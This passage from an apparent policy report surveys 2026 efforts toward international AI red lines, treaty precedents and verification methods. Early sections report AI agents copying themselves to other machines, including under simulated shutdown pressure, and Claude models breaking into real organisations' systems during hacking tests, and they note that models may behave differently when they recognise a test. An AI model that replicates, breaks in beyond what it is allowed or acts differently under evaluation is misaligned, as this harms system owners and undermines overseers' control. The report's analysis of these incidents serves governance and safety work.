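| Pan and colleagues, 2025, shutdown scenario | No | An unrelated task and signs of a planned shutdown | Some successes |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Tools and the name of a vulnerable target | Up to 33 percent for copies of the model itself |

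The Palisade experiment shows a breach, at least against easy targets, if the red line bans an ability. The agents worked out by themselves how to break in, copy the files and start the new system. But the researchers had ordered the copying, so it shows no breach if the line bans conduct.

The shutdown scenario comes closest to a breach on both readings, although the researchers had staged it. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. These tests suit the conduct reading better than a direct order does. Even so, an agent told to keep a service running may reasonably treat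 making extra copies as part of the job, so whether it has breached the red line depends largely on what "explicit" means.

None of these experiments shows a model carrying out the whole sequence, including the break-in, on its own initiative. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

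The conduct reading also leaves a large gap, because a criminal who launches a self-copying agent has approved the copying. Experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping human control. A treaty would therefore do better with two separate rules, one on abilities that specifies the test conditions and another on copying onto machines without their owners' permission.

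### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how much the cyberattack line depends on its phrase "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. It added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

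The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) reports a total of 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's tests by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, with no known harm.

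In Anthropic's tests, people had asked for attacks, though not on those organisations, and the models carried out the break-ins themselves. If crossing the line requires serious losses, a break-in alone does not prove that a model has crossed it. But the Beijing line bans an ability, and a model that can get into a real organisation's systems may well be able to do serious damage there. The incidents are strong but not conclusive evidence that some models are at or over the line.

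The World Economic Forum council's version is much easier to apply. It prohibits AI systems from breaking into computer systems without authorisation, whatever the loss. All four of Anthropic's cases would breach that rule, and an inspector would not need to estimate any damage.

But an inspector would first have to find out about the break-in. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first automated search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. If a developer with full access to its own records can miss a breach, an outsider who depends on the developer's reports will probably miss more. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty to report may be partly to blame.

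### Putting numbers on harm

Words like "serious" and "substantially" would be easier to apply if they came with numbers. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to produce these numbers as part of their plan for common floors. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do the calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

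Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |

The added harm is $25 million a year. The method estimates an attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into stages and multiplying the chances of success at each stage. If three stages succeed 50, 20 and 20 percent of the time, the overall chance is 2 percent. If a model raises the last stage's success rate to 30 percent, the overall chance rises to 3 percent. Splitting the attack into stages lets auditors use results from simulated networks, where they can see how far a model gets.

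Another multiplier reflects how widely the model is available and is set at 1 for public access through an online service. If restricting access to selected customers cut the multiplier to 0.2, the added harm in the example would fall to $5 million. Releasing the weights could raise the multiplier above 1, because users could then remove the safeguards.

With these steps laid out, companies and regulators could argue about particular numbers instead of what "severe" means. The numbers are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of their other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions, so the method is not ready to be used for setting a legal limit.

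The evidence is weaker in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little to support any figure. There the method only helps to identify which data are missing, so the Beijing red line on weapons has no number.

They treat automated AI research differently, since it has no single route to harm. Their test is to measure AI progress, work out the usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. If a capability index normally rose by 10 points a year, for example, a rise of 20 in the year after a laboratory began using a new model for its research would be a warning. But the test can detect an acceleration only once it has begun, and someone would still have to show that the model, rather than extra chips, caused it.

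### Researchers' doubts about concrete lines

The people closest to automated AI research disagree about whether a red line would help. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

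Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split over red lines. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it directly.

A forecasting researcher at a non-profit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A ban on self-improvement is too vague to enforce, since almost any software that helps to build AI could count. A ban on models that score above a certain level on a research test is enforceable, but a model could exceed that level and pose little danger, or fall short of it and still speed up research in other ways.

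In the replication studies, for example, the Fudan team chose a concrete test and two models passed it in 2024, but no uncontrolled spread of AI followed. Concrete tests can still be useful, because a result can trigger closer inspection without being treated as proof of danger. The Venice dialogue's early-warning thresholds would work this way.

Other participants worried about timing, because a red line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a reasonable argument for them when countries don't trust each other's judgement.

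The study shows the range of objections but is weaker evidence of how common they are, because only 14 percent of those invited took part and the sample was not random. Field and colleagues also defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response", so some participants who accepted the idea might still reject an outright ban.

### What inspectors can check

Verification works best on large, physical things, such as chips and data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed.

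Inspectors could check for a forbidden training run by accounting for how the chips were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of those hours, only 200,000 are left, so a training run that needed 5 million could not have taken place there that month. Confirming the declared work without seeing trade secrets is difficult. One possible method is to re-run samples of the work in a computing centre that both sides trust.

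*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do such checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Countries could start on these quite soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

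| What inspectors want to know | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips where they should be? | Visits, counting and cameras | Could start now, given access |
| Did known chips run a large forbidden training run? | Chip-time accounting, sensors, re-running samples | Needs years of research |
| Is the model under test the one in use? | Secure computing on the chips | Simple versions are close, but a state might defeat them |
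| Is there a secret data centre? | Tracking chip supply, intelligence, whistleblowers | Partial, and very hard against a capable state |
| Is anyone doing small-scale forbidden research? | Whistleblowers and intelligence | No reliable method |
| Does a model lack a dangerous ability? | Evaluations | Not currently possible |

The methods in Baker and colleagues' study are for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but much important research is far smaller. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

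Checks on large data centres would not detect every breach of the replication line, because Qwen3.6-27B can break into a machine and copy itself there using a single chip. Inspectors might be able to verify how a developer trained a model, but they could not track every copy once its weights were public. A treaty that limited large training runs would be much easier to verify than the Beijing lines, although training size is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

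Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues that checks must be continuous and independent, and that rival countries should design them together. Developers update models quickly, so a certificate issued before release would soon be out of date. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong wants systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, with cryptography to protect the weights and data. Such records would help check compliance with bans on actions, such as power seeking or unauthorised break-ins, but would not show what else the model could have done.

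Baker and colleagues call for further research on tamper-proof enclosures, computing centres that rival states could both trust, and software that uses intercepted data to check whether a cluster ran only what its owner declared. They also want pilot programmes, and teams that try to defeat each method before a treaty relies on it. Evaluators also need tests that still work on models that can detect when they are being tested.

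Until then, verification would depend heavily on people willing to report violations, and that may work less well as AI improves. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only computing power. Fewer researchers would then be able to expose it.

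## Have governments agreed on any red lines?

As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines for AI on anything like the scale that the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted. They had a few older bans on particular uses and a new, loosely worded US-China understanding about military decisions. Governments can ban something before they know how to inspect for it, as they did with biological weapons in 1972.

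### Bans that existed before 2026

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This red line on the use of AI matches one of the Global Call's examples. But the two presidents only affirmed it at a meeting in Lima, and neither country can check what the other has built into its command systems.

In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

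Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned a list of uses since February 2025, including social scoring, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may still use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. The Act also does not cover military systems.

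A 2024 Council of Europe treaty requires its parties to consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but leaves the decision to each party.

The best survey of national rules is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Korea and the UK. It identifies 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 are on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

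About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities, or about five across all twenty jurisdictions. None of the 127 bans defines a capability level at which it takes effect. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability.

Countries that worry about the same danger have written very different rules. On loss of control, Schwab and colleagues found an Emirati ethics principle against AI autonomously hurting or deceiving people, limits on self-replication in New South Wales, and an Indian guideline that requires human approval for critical actions. The EU's Code of Practice includes a duty not to proceed. These rules are too different to combine into one clause, so diplomats would have to draft a new one.

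Enforcement is even weaker. About 56 percent of the prohibitions do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. The share is higher among the absolute bans (27 of 39) because these tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing.

The study leaves out the US, China and military AI. But it suggests that red lines on how AI is used would be easier to negotiate than red lines on how it behaves, because legislatures can build on existing criminal law and online safety rules.

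### Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

The first big meeting of 2026, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. Its declaration offered voluntary initiatives. In Seoul in 2024, 27 nations had promised to develop shared risk thresholds, but the New Delhi summit did not produce any.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their participation helps a process that needs broad consent. But the General Assembly set up the Dialogue for governments to exchange experience, and its mandate does not cover military AI.

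Later that month Xi opened a conference in Shanghai, attended by representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. The closing text, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), has fifteen points. It calls for AI to remain "always" under human control and asks leading companies to equip their models with "necessary guardrails". It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on their authority and that their actions should be traceable. The statement sets out these aims but does not name anything that an AI system must never do.

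Governments also signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It is meant to help countries of the Global South develop and govern AI, and its principles include respect for sovereignty. Nothing in the chair's description suggests that the organization will carry out inspections.

### The September call

On 21 September, almost exactly a year after the launch of the Global Call, a group of governments published their own appeal. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently broken into real-world systems. It makes three requests:

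1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

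Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. None of the 20 countries is home to a frontier developer. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

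The third request comes closest to what the red-lines campaign wants, but crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting. The first request is for "mandatory" testing by companies, but no signatory commits to passing the law that would make it mandatory.

### Trump and Xi

The US and China held their own talks on AI. Their leaders discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Officials had held a first AI dialogue by the time Xi arrived in Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted that dialogue with Trump's public rejection of the idea.

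Trump made that rejection plain on 24 September, when he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. In the same remarks, reported in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), he claimed that China took the same position. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai statement, which had called for guardrails two months earlier.

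China and the United States did agree during the visit to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs but quoted an analyst who saw an effort to make stability more durable.

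If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing could use an incident channel to ask whether it was under attack before deciding how to respond. But having the channel does not make such a break-in a violation, and under the published summaries neither side has to report one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports this second-hand, and its quotations may have passed through translation, so the wording may not be exact.

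*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives two descriptions of the understanding, both from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

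A single drone that chooses and kills its own target would break the first rule but probably not the second, because one strike is unlikely to count as a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence for an hour or one who approves a list of targets in seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

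Even so, this is the year's only new government commitment that resembles a red line. It goes beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding and comes from the two countries that matter most for military AI.

### Bridgetown

Four days later, Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

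Guterres also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but that was not part of the proposed framework. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the ban and the framework.

National leaders made the more forceful proposals at the summit. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said AI sales should be conditional on buyers being able to cut off a model in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. allAfrica reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call.

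| 2026 event | Prohibition | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi summit, February | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July | None | None | None |
| Shanghai chair's statement, July | None, only the aim of human control | None between countries | None |
| Call for Control, September | None | Proposes testing and an institution to enable verification | None |
| Trump and Xi, September | None | A channel for incidents, without inspections | None |
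| Trump and Xi, November | No major military action without a human | None | None |
| Guterres in Bridgetown, November | None in the proposed framework | Proposes common testing and independent oversight | None |

### The deadline

The Global Call demanded an operational agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments were far from reaching one.

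Governments had not reached the campaign's easier goal either, a UN resolution or joint statement that would open negotiations. The September call is a joint statement by willing states, but it doesn't open negotiations or list any red lines. In late November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a framework, which implies that negotiations had not started. His timetable runs to November 2027.

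Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could clarify the military understanding there, although a wider agreement with enforcement would be very surprising. The next opportunity may be the UK's G20 presidency, during which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Rival states have banned dangerous things before, and campaigners cite those bans when others doubt that red lines for AI are feasible. But the treaties worked in very different ways.

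| Treaty | How others check | The largest powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspectors visit nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons | US and Soviet Union joined at the start, China in 1992 | Few new nuclear states, but inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | US and Soviet Union joined at the start, China in 1984 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
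| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | US joined at the start, China in 1991 | Members phased out nearly all the listed chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | US, Russia and China all joined | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | National reports and, on request, fact-finding missions | US, Russia and China stayed out | More than 160 members, though five European countries have since left |

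The biological weapons treaty shows that governments can agree on a ban without verification, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's original sponsors, cheated for nearly twenty years. An AI treaty signed before inspection methods are ready would carry the same risk of cheating.

The landmine ban is the best precedent for going ahead without the great powers, and for the Global Call's timetable. In October 1996, Canada challenged other governments to sign a ban by the end of the following year, and they did. The chemical weapons treaty, which the great powers helped negotiate, took more than a decade. The Global Call allowed about fifteen months for an agreement, which made sense only for a treaty without the great powers.

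But a country that bans self-copying AI at home is still exposed to models trained elsewhere, whereas one that clears its own minefields protects its farmers whatever other countries do. The landmine treaty has also weakened, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it when they felt threatened by Russia, which is not a member.

The ozone treaty is a more useful model for a coalition. Its members restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. But the treaty had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas the skills that let a model break into a computer are largely the same ones that help it find and fix security flaws. The gases could also be measured from outside a country, while a forbidden AI model can't be detected in air samples. When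 emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. AI inspectors could similarly look for chips and data centres, but this would only help them detect big training runs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep the most capable systems might be easier for them to accept, but much harder for other countries.

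### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration objects to global rules for three main reasons. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His remark about the Department of Justice suggests that he also thinks American law is enough. Finally, he sees AI as a race, and told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

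The second objection is the weakest, since American prosecutors have little power over a developer in Hangzhou. The third is more serious, because a country that expects its rival to cheat has reason to refuse a limit it would otherwise welcome. Bessent argued that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. But he also said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If so, the administration accepts that some limits are worth having even in a race, and the dispute is over which limits.

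China sounds much friendlier to the idea. Xi told Trump in September that AI should always be under human control, and the Shanghai statement gives the UN the central role in governing it. Yet China has not proposed a ban on any specific capability. The Shanghai statement also promotes open-source AI as a "vital" path to inclusive development, but open-source AI would make a ban on self-replication harder to enforce.

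Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". The record of 2026 fits her view, since the two countries agreed on a channel for emergencies and a human role in war but not on any limits to AI development.

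### A coalition without both countries

Some governments could still act first and use their markets as leverage, as Macron suggests and the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024. If a developer earned $6 billion a year in the coalition's countries and keeping to a red line cost it $2 billion, it would comply. If the cost were $8 billion, because rivals that ignored the line would win its customers in other countries, it would do better to leave the coalition's countries.

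Experts disagree about whether compliance would spread beyond the coalition. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that it would not, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The opposing argument is that safety measures under the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs too much. A ban on a capability would clearly apply to the model itself, since a company cannot remove a dangerous ability with paperwork.

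The study also discusses a critique by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should give up trying to constrain frontier developers and instead govern how people use AI. He argues that international rules cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. He is probably right about research that never leaves an American or Chinese laboratory, because a company that sells nothing abroad has no foreign sales to lose.

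But much of the danger comes from models that companies do release, and a coalition has some power over those. It could require independent tests before sale, agree on what counts as failing, and keep models that fail out of its markets. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of their twenty jurisdictions already have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others could give theirs that power without waiting for the US or China.
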